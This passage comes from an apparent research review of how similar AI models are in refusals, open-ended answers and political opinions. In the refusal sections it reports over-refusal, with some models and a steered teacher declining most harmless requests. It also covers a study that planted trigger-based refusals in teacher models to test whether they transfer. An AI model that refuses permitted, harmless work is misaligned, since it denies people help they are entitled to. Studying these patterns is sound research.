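The distilled models refused far more of the harmless moral questions, yet more readily answered questions about events they could not know about. They protected personal data better, but their safety score on HADES, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, fell from 80% to 20%. One teacher's refusal policy seems unlikely to explain all of these changes, though Kini and colleagues did not test the teacher, so some of this behavior could have come from it.

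The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. DeepSeek built one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from a mathematics base model, not from the assistant used for comparison, so some of the missing refusals may be ones the student never had.

### Refusals that pass through probabilities but not text

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a refusal habit passes from teacher to student. They trained teachers to refuse prompts containing a certain trigger and answer all others normally. The teachers refused almost every prompt with the trigger. Students then learned from a teacher's responses to 3,000 ordinary Dolly prompts, through either sequence or logit distillation.

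The trigger that transferred best was a combination of common words. Students trained to imitate the teacher's written answers (sequence distillation) refused 0 to 3% of prompts containing it, about the same as before training, while students trained to match the teacher's probabilities (logit distillation) refused 19 to 85.5%. With three rarer triggers, logit distillation produced refusal rates of 6.5 to 46%, and sequence distillation again had almost no effect.

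If a teacher has a 1% chance of opening an answer with "I'm sorry", its output probabilities will show this every time, even though most of its written answers won't. A refusal that depends on a rare trigger therefore rarely shows up in ordinary text but can still affect the probabilities.

Skill transferred much more easily. When Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and had them answer the same kind of everyday prompts, students that imitated the written answers improved on GPQA from 26% to 31% on average. Most of the experiments used a single training run, and every student came from the same model family as its teacher, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but the gap between 0 to 3% and 19 to 85.5% is too large for these limitations to explain.

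Like these planted refusals, refusals of harmful requests appear only under certain conditions, which a dataset of coding tasks rarely meets. The analogy is imperfect because real refusals cover a broad range of requests, and a model may show related caution in ordinary answers. But the result suggests that a rival who can obtain only text will copy fewer refusals than a company that distills its own model and can read the probabilities.

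A developer can also distill refusals on purpose. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by copying the student and adding a steering vector for refusal to the copy's internal activations. This teacher refused 96 to 100% of 805 harmless instructions, including a request to say who Larry Page is.

The student then learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation. It wrote answers to 100 harmful requests, and training compared its probabilities with the teacher's for only 50 tokens closely tied to refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful". Across seven safety tests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. None of the four students refused more than 4% of the harmless instructions.

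The choice of training prompts probably helps explain this, since the student never learned how its teacher would respond to a harmless request. SafeSteer shows that a student can acquire a teacher's safety behavior without its over-refusal, but the teacher was a modified copy of the student, which could already refuse. The result therefore doesn't show that one company's refusal policy can transfer to another company's model.

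### Whether distilled models lack safeguards

Anthropic claimed that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, but gave no measurement to support this. The claim is right about classifiers, which stay on the provider's servers. The experiments above make it plausible for refusals that the teacher model itself generates, too. But a distiller can add its own safeguards afterwards, and refusal rates suggest that some of the accused labs do.

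Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. These covered 47 tasks in three versions each: one for a harmless human protein, one for a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one for a toxin or other protein under the strictest controls (the "dual-use" version). They also included 15 prompts that any model should refuse. The table uses Applied Scientific Intelligence's public *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which lists each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts and its discrimination score, the refusal rate on clearly dangerous prompts minus the harmless rate. Adding the two gives the last column, the refusal rate on clearly dangerous prompts.

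| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 0% | 9% | 73% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B (Alibaba) | 3% | 9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
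| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 1% |

DeepSeek's models fit Anthropic's description, but Kimi K2.6 contradicts it, at least in biology. Kimi refused more harmless requests than any Claude model on the leaderboard. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot at times forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. If this was already happening when Kimi was tested, it could have affected Kimi's figures, but it could hardly explain why Kimi refused more harmless requests than Claude did. Refusal rates also don't follow the amount of Claude data each lab allegedly took. MiniMax had the largest count in Anthropic's February figures, yet its model refused far less than Kimi.

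Mistral and Meta are not among the companies Anthropic accused, but their models each refused about as few clearly dangerous requests as DeepSeek V3.2, so a lack of refusals is poor evidence that a model was distilled illicitly. Claude's figures partly reflect its filters. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Claude's refusals carried the same reason code, which they attribute more to Anthropic's service than to the model's weights. The benchmark also covers only one field, and a count of refusals may miss some of a model's safeguards.

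A distiller can even use a teacher to give a student refusals that the teacher lacks. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. Political refusals can also depend on the language as well as the developer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to DeepSeek R1-0528's, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

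### How often models refuse the same requests

Few studies measure whether different developers' models refuse the same requests. Most compare overall refusal rates, which can mislead because two models could each refuse half of the prompts in a set without refusing any of the same ones.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It tested fourteen set-ups, each a model with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, on 279 requests in Russian for text that would breach a professional code of ethics. Claude Sonnet 5 refused about two thirds of the requests, and the least cautious model refused under 1%. The eleven set-ups that most often produced text in breach of a code refused 274 times in total, and Claude also refused the same request in 92% of those cases. If their refusals had been unrelated to Claude's, the figure would have been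 66%.

The models' refusals thus suggest largely similar rankings of which requests are worst, but different thresholds for declining. Distillation from a common teacher could produce the similar rankings, but so could the requests themselves, since some breaches are more blatant than others and any model trained on human writing might recognize the blatant ones. Anichkov and colleagues' comparison cannot separate these explanations. Their data also show that refusal rates can change greatly within one company's line of models. Qwen3.6-27B refused 49% of the requests, while the older Qwen3-32B refused only 2%.

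Models from different developers also refuse in different ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that, in a set of hard scenarios, OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright more often than other models, while Claude models tended to explain their refusals. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in scenes where a user pushes back and found that habits such as warning the user or offering an alternative differed by company.

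Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three small models with nearly the same accuracy, 30 to 32%. When they didn't correctly answer questions about events after their training, Llama declined 97.5% of the time, Qwen declined only about a third of the time, and Gemma fell in between.

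On this evidence, distillation between companies spreads skills without making models' refusals similar. The 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts, even though several of the developers allegedly distilled the same teacher. How often a model refuses seems to depend mainly on its developer's own post-training and filters. Refusals are more likely to become similar among one company's models, because the company can distill refusals on purpose and has access to the teacher's probabilities.

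## How alike models are when many answers are acceptable

Models from different developers refuse different requests, but when they answer an open-ended one, their answers are often very similar. Two models may agree on a mathematics problem because both are right. But a request for a joke, a business idea or the name of a tree has many good answers, so correctness can't explain why models keep giving the same one.

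Researchers measure how similar models' answers are mainly by comparing the meaning of whole answers, or by asking for a single word and counting how often models choose the same one. The results are hard to interpret without comparing them with people's answers, because people also favor some answers over others.

### Comparing the meaning of whole answers

To compare whole answers, researchers usually run them through an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

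Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this measure to 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4 chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". Each model answered every request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models. Rewording the request made little difference. In a smaller test, the average similarity was 0.82 among a model's answers to one wording and 0.78 among its answers to different wordings.

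Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one.

In distillation, a developer might use several teachers to keep a student's answers varied. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not work, since teachers from different labs often give much the same answers.

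The study's weak point is its baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only about 0.1. But any two answers to the metaphor request will be short English texts about time, and that alone makes them similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They grouped the answers by idea in two ways, by clustering the vectors and by having Claude Fable 5 label the texts.

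The median similarity of these different-idea pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as a sign of convergence. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but the answers are still more alike than that alone explains. This baseline may be too strict, because models wrote all of its answers and any style they share makes different ideas look more alike.

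Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the study's best-known example. The first version of *Artificial Hivemind* described the time metaphors as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label the original answers, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. Of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used the river. The answers were more concentrated than two clusters would suggest, with some rarer images such as candles and glaciers. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the weaver secondary. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example overstates how alike models are in general.

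Simply rewording the prompt recovers some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and Claude found more of the answers impossible to classify.

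*Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid online volunteers, but did not use them because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2026) did compare models with people in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, using three standard creativity tasks, according to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*. Different models' answers resembled one another far more than different people's did, even after the researchers controlled for the main confounding factors.

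### One word from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty labs to answer 96 prompts, up to eight times each. Almost all the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Two answers counted as a match only if they were the same word, ignoring differences in capitals, plurals and spelling, so the comparison used no embeddings.

Each model gets a score called answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unusual its answers are among those of all the other models. For a single answer *a*, the score in bits is

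s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 and V keeps the score finite when nobody else gave the answer.

Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to the tree prompt and named ten different trees, with "oak" given 790 times and "maple" 12 times. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or about 0.09 bits, and "maple" scores −log₂(13/842), or about 6.02. A model that said "oak" seven times and "maple" once would average 0.83 bits for trees. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers to all the prompts. Each additional bit means that the model's answers are, on average, half as likely to come from the other models.

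The real answers were about as concentrated as in this example. "Oak" made up 95% of answers to the tree prompt, "hammer" 95% for tools, and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity".

Models weren't just choosing common words, since "serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words they picked. The one-word limit doesn't explain the pattern either. When Parikh removed it, "oak" still came first in about 95% of answers.

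Answers in other categories were much less concentrated. Honesty, the most popular virtue, made up only 23% of answers. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone, but 88% when 44 of the models were asked for a precious stone.

Models that avoid the most common answer usually agree on the second choice. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison, and mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Asking for something unusual produced more variety, but a few answers were still much more common than the rest. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, three times as many as for an ordinary fruit, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

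Models still differ in how conventional they are, with scores ranging from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from American frontier labs and Chinese labs were about equally conventional, averaging 1.54 and 1.59 bits, while small open models averaged 2.33. Conformity also depends partly on settings. Of 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it.

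Models in the same family also share rare answers. Of the 93 models with relatives in the census, 56 had unusual answers most similar to those of a relative. Parikh's simulations, which preserved each model's general tendency to avoid popular answers, predicted 43. But no single pair stood out among the 5,460 possible pairs, so one-word answers at this scale can't show whether one particular model descends from another.

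### How much people agree

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published surveys in which participants listed as many examples of a category as they could. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, while the most common first answer among people made up 36%. When listing trees, for example, only 31% of people named an oak first. Models were more concentrated than people in 18 of the 20 categories.

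Models almost never gave some of the answers that were popular with people. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. The clearest exception was countries, because 66% of the participants, who were American students, named the United States. Models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across Japan, France and other countries.

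This gap may be somewhat misleading because the participants were undergraduates around 2004 and had a different task from the models. Each model also answered eight times, but the gap remained when Parikh gave each model one vote. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer then took 75% of models' votes and 34% of people's.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with people who highlighted online articles for their own purposes rather than for an experiment. It uses 2,523 sets of highlights across 120 documents, collected from a website that hid other readers' highlights unless someone turned them on. Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked 18 models to rank every sentence in each document by importance, and took the top fifth as the model's highlights. When a reader had marked more sentences than that, they randomly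 selected that number from the reader's highlights.

Two sets of highlights can overlap just because both favor sentences in similar positions or of similar lengths. To correct for this, the researchers calculated the overlap expected if each highlighted sentence were replaced by another of similar length and position. Excess agreement is the actual overlap minus the expected overlap, divided by the number of sentences in each set. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 chose 62.3% of the same sentences when 42.0% was expected, an excess of 0.203. Two readers chose 29.2% of the same sentences when 25.2% was expected, an excess of 0.040.

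| Who is compared | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and its own second answer | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | 0.093 |
| Median pair of small models | 0.041 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

The pair from rival labs agreed about three quarters as much as GPT-5.4 agreed with itself. That pair is unusually close, but even the median pair agreed more than twice as much as two readers did. Small models agreed with each other only about as much as readers did, so not all language models are this alike. None of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other.

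Two features of the comparison favor higher agreement among the models. The models' highlights were their top choices, while the readers' were often a random sample of what they had marked. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe sampled the models' choices in the same way, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.122, about three times the readers' figure. The models also shared an instruction, and the readers had none. In a follow-up test, changing a model's goal from ranking importance to predicting readers' highlights cut its agreement with its original choices to 39% of its normal self-agreement, while rewording the original instruction cut it only to 91%. The shared goal may therefore explain part of the models' likeness, although some of the drop could be because the model was worse at predicting highlights.

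### Similar meaning, different form

Two models can make the same point without writing in the same way. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 requests using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They calculated three average distances for each measure: between two answers by the same model to one request (D_intra), between two models' answers to one request (D_inter), and between answers drawn at random from any request and model (D_random). They combined these into a likeness score:

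N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

A score of 1 means answers from two models differ no more than repeated answers from one model. A score of 0 means they differ as much as random pairs. With embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.91. This method largely avoids the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, because the within-model and between-model comparisons both use answers to the same request.

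| What is compared | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.24 |
| Stock openings | 0.12 |
| Stock closings | 0.10 |

Models thus tend to give similar content in different words, and their answers differ most in how they begin and end. Someone who uses two assistants may notice different styles but still get the same ideas.

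Qiu and colleagues also asked people to judge 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning and 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Sentence-by-sentence matching had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings for meaning. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Embeddings can therefore exaggerate how alike two answers are. Still, the score of 0.81 for sentence-by-sentence matching suggests that models do share much of their specific content.

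### Whether models are becoming more alike

The evidence that models are alike is stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of change, covers 69 model versions from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The first test asked for unusual uses of ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer, and the second used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Gaps in the data left 68 models for one test and 67 for the other.

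Patel and colleagues divided the releases into nine periods and measured the distance between models from different providers within each period, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. On the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the other requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model from each family in each period, and the trend was downward every time. But the earliest periods contain few models, so each one has a lot of influence, and each model answered each request only once.

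The other studies give a less consistent picture.

| Study | Models compared over time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Up to 68 models, 2023 to 2026 | More alike in overall meaning |
| Qiu and colleagues | 15 open models, 2024 to 2026 | More alike in overall meaning, less alike on most measures that changed |
| Parikh | 58 models from six providers | No clear overall trend once similar tiers are compared |
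| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | 18 models, 2024 to 2026 | Excess agreement rose from 0.056 to 0.178 |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend as Patel and colleagues when they used embeddings, with the distance between models falling 10% from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose 9.6%. Models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. Differences in stock closings more than doubled, while the use of lists became more alike. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on most measures. Models may therefore be converging on the same broad themes while differing more in details and wording.

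The studies also differ in which models they compare. Patel and colleagues compared models released at about the same time, while Parikh compared each model with all the others in the census, old and new. Parikh's method shows whether newer models give more of the census's popular answers, which isn't quite the same as whether each generation is more uniform than the last.

In the census, newer releases were not clearly more conventional overall when Parikh compared only models of the same tier. The correlation between release order and surprisal within each provider's line was −0.27 across all tiers, but some lines had moved from large models to small, fast ones. Within tiers, it shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did become more conventional, while several of the fifth-generation Claude models moved away from the popular answers.

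This problem is more serious in the highlighting study. Its 2024 group had four open models, one closed model and no frontier models, while its 2026 group had five closed models and one open one, with three of the six at the frontier. Agreement could therefore have risen because of the models' size or the kind of company that made them, rather than the passage of time. Nakayashiki and Watanabe later tested four newer OpenAI models and found that the models' agreement with GPT-5.4 did not rise steadily from one release to the next, but those releases spanned only a few months.

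Qiu and colleagues came closest to a balanced comparison. For each year, they used one open model from each of five families, chosen to be as similar in size as possible. They left out large commercial models, which may have changed differently, because collecting dozens of answers to every request would have cost too much.

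## How alike models' political and moral opinions are

Models from different developers mostly give similar answers to general political and moral questions, and those answers are usually somewhat left of center. But the models can give opposite answers on a few disputes that matter to a developer's own government. Some researchers conclude that models converge on a progressive or libertarian-left position wherever they are made, while others conclude that models reflect their creators' ideology. The evidence for each view depends heavily on what the researchers asked, in which language, and how they handled refusals.

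### Sixty-six models and the Swiss parliament

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared the political positions of Chinese and Western models using Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views. The 66 models came from five countries and answered in German, choosing "yes" (scored 100), "rather yes" (75), "rather no" (25) or "no" (0). Barmettler used 67 of the questions to find the main axes along which 184 elected members of parliament differed, then placed the models on those axes.

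All 66 models landed in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's center. They were less spread out along the left–right axis than the politicians within four of the six main parties. Barmettler scored the agreement between two sets of answers, a and b, as

100 × (1 − mean[(a − b)²] / 100²).

Two sets of answers that differ by 25 points on every question, such as "yes" against "rather yes", have an agreement score of 93.75%. The leading models of different families averaged 92.3% agreement with one another, compared with 88.6% for politicians in the same party.

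A model's country of origin did not predict its position (p = 0.872), though failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The questions were also about Swiss policy, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, on which the Chinese government has no official position. A Chinese model could therefore answer these questions as other models do and still repeat the Chinese government's view on Tibet.

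Role-play gives similar results. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a city declaring itself a sanctuary for immigrants, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models scored the answers on liberal and conservative traits, and *PoliticsBench* combined these scores into a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 (Claude) and 39 (Llama), including DeepSeek at 37 and two versions of Qwen at about 26. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this was not significantly different from zero.

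The judges scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5, so zero is not quite neutral on this scale. Relative to that score, the seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23. This baseline is rough, but it makes the seven look more moderate and Grok more of an outlier.

Other methods mostly give similar results. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) classified all eight models it tested as libertarian-left, based on the arguments they stressed in free text. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes with real parliamentary votes and found the models left-leaning or centrist. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the lean appeared mainly in larger models that engaged reliably with the questions.

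### Where the creator's country shows

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using prompts that didn't mention politics or opinions. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favorable its own description was. The researchers tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

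Western models were relatively favorable to advocates of equality, minority groups and human rights, while models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. American models asked in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models asked in Chinese, which were much more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Even American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values.

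Before comparing regions, however, Buyl and colleagues subtracted each tag's average rating, which removes whatever the models have in common. If American models rated human rights advocates at 0.80 out of 1 and Chinese models at 0.76, the centered scores would be +0.02 and −0.02. The two groups would appear on opposite sides of the average, even though both approve of human rights advocates. Barmettler's map can instead miss disagreements, because its axes come from disputes among Swiss politicians and a dispute over Hong Kong would hardly register on it. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

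In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, using three wordings for each and taking the majority answer. All nine agreed on 11 issues, including that Ukraine is justified in its war with Russia and that migrant workers in the Gulf are treated unfairly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair to match on all 24. The table shows how often each of the other models differed from GPT-5.

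| Model | Differences from GPT-5 | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | Arab Spring |
| o3-mini | 2 | Arab Spring, Kashmir |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Tibet, intervention to protect human rights |
| Grok-3-mini | 2 | Children's autonomy, religion in politics |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | Children's autonomy, Arab Spring |
| DeepSeek | 6 | Five on China, Kuril Islands |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | Religion in politics, Tibet, artificial islands, Arab Spring, name of the Persian Gulf, Kuril Islands, Crimea |

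DeepSeek gave the same answer as GPT-5 on 18 of the 24 issues, and it took the Chinese government's side on all five about China. The French Mistral-7B differed from GPT-5 on seven issues, but its answers follow no obvious national line, and on four of those seven at least one wording of the question drew the opposite answer. Disagreement alone is therefore poor evidence of a creator's ideology, but DeepSeek's disagreements are better evidence because they are concentrated on issues where its government has a strong position. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) similarly found that DeepSeek favored Western leaders overall but rated Xi Jinping higher than other models did.

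A government's positions also differ from its people's values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' answers with people's answers to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and ethics. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.817 with China. When asked in English, two American models, GPT-5 (0.835) and Llama 3 (0.824), were slightly closer to Chinese opinion than DeepSeek-R1 was. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise found that American values persist in Chinese models. But *AI Bias*, which used the same survey, reports meaningful differences between GPT and Llama on one side and DeepSeek and Qwen on the other.

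Models from one lab can differ a great deal too. The Economist gave questions from this survey to 25 frontier models, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Tunguz points out in *Godless Hippies AI Models Values* that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are very close together on the resulting map, while DeepSeek R1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values. Nationality can't explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models, since both are Chinese.

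### From principles to ballots

Asking models about concrete decisions can change both which way they lean and how alike they look. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and had them vote yes or no. Gemini refused to vote on nearly all of them, leaving eight models. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist Die Mitte. On the referenda, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes, although with eight models only a strong link would be detectable.

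The models' answers were also less alike than before. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Llama 4 on about 31, so they must have disagreed on at least 28. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, which looks more like an aversion to change than an ideology. Barmettler suggests that models may endorse a progressive principle but reject a specific bill that has costs. Moving from four answer options to two probably lowered agreement overall, but that alone would not change which party the models agreed with most.

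Small details of a prompt can matter just as much. The Washington Post asked chatbots political questions and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes rerunning the test on two of these models and removing the Post's restrictions one after another. The first row gives the Post's figures.

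| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words, ninth-grade language | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, an idea few Republicans support either. Much of the apparent bias thus came from the Post's questions and format. But a stricter scoring of the last set of answers, which also considered framing and conclusions, still put 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of center, compared with 16% of Claude's. The two companies' models therefore do seem to differ in how far left they lean.

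### The language of the question

Buyl and colleagues' starkest contrast is between models from different countries that were also prompted in different languages. They still found regional differences when they averaged over languages, so language isn't the whole explanation, but it can explain a good deal. *Model Audit* put 828 political prompts to nine commercial models, most of them American, in English and in Chinese. Every model was more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

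In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the influence of the language from that of the model. For each combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, they had the model write ten passages in favor of a position, ten against and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favor from those against, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1. Language, including its interaction with the topic, explained 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, while all effects involving the model explained 12%. The models also shifted in similar ways, with the average of ten models predicting the eleventh's pattern across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61.

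Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and the rest came from differences among prompts within the same language and topic. The scale runs between each model's own idea of the two sides, so the method won't show if one model's case for immigration is far more radical than another's.

Some models change their answers with the language of the question much more often than others. In Barmettler's referendum test, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 98% of proposals, while Mistral did so on only 50%. A study that uses only one language may therefore find agreement between models that it would not find in another.

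### What to do with a refusal

How researchers count a model's refusals can change the result. In Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, Mistral refused to vote on 42% of the referenda and voted yes on 82% of the rest. If the refusals counted as no votes, its yes rate would fall to about 48%. In the main questionnaire analysis, Barmettler scored missing answers at the neutral midpoint, which pulls a model toward the center, but the models' leftward displacement persisted under other ways of scoring them.

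Leaving refusals out of a comparison can make models look more alike than they are. If a Chinese model declines to discuss dissidents but answers questions about taxes, it would be compared with American models only on taxes. CAISI found that Chinese models' censorship can be much heavier in Chinese than in English. Western models refuse too, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer two political quizzes.

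The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* also drops refusals. It ranks people, companies and countries by making each model choose between two at a time, with questions such as which country's growing influence it would more welcome. The researchers present each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first option, and turn the choices into Elo ratings like those used in chess. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the estimated chance that the model picks A is

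1 / (1 + 10^[(R(B) − R(A)) / 400]).

A lead of 191 points means the model would pick the higher-ranked option three times out of four. The dashboard shows rankings from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built it, report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". That finding describes which people, companies and countries rank higher, and doesn't measure how closely the models agree. Forced choices also reveal preferences that a model might never express in ordinary conversation.

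### A hypothesis about distillation

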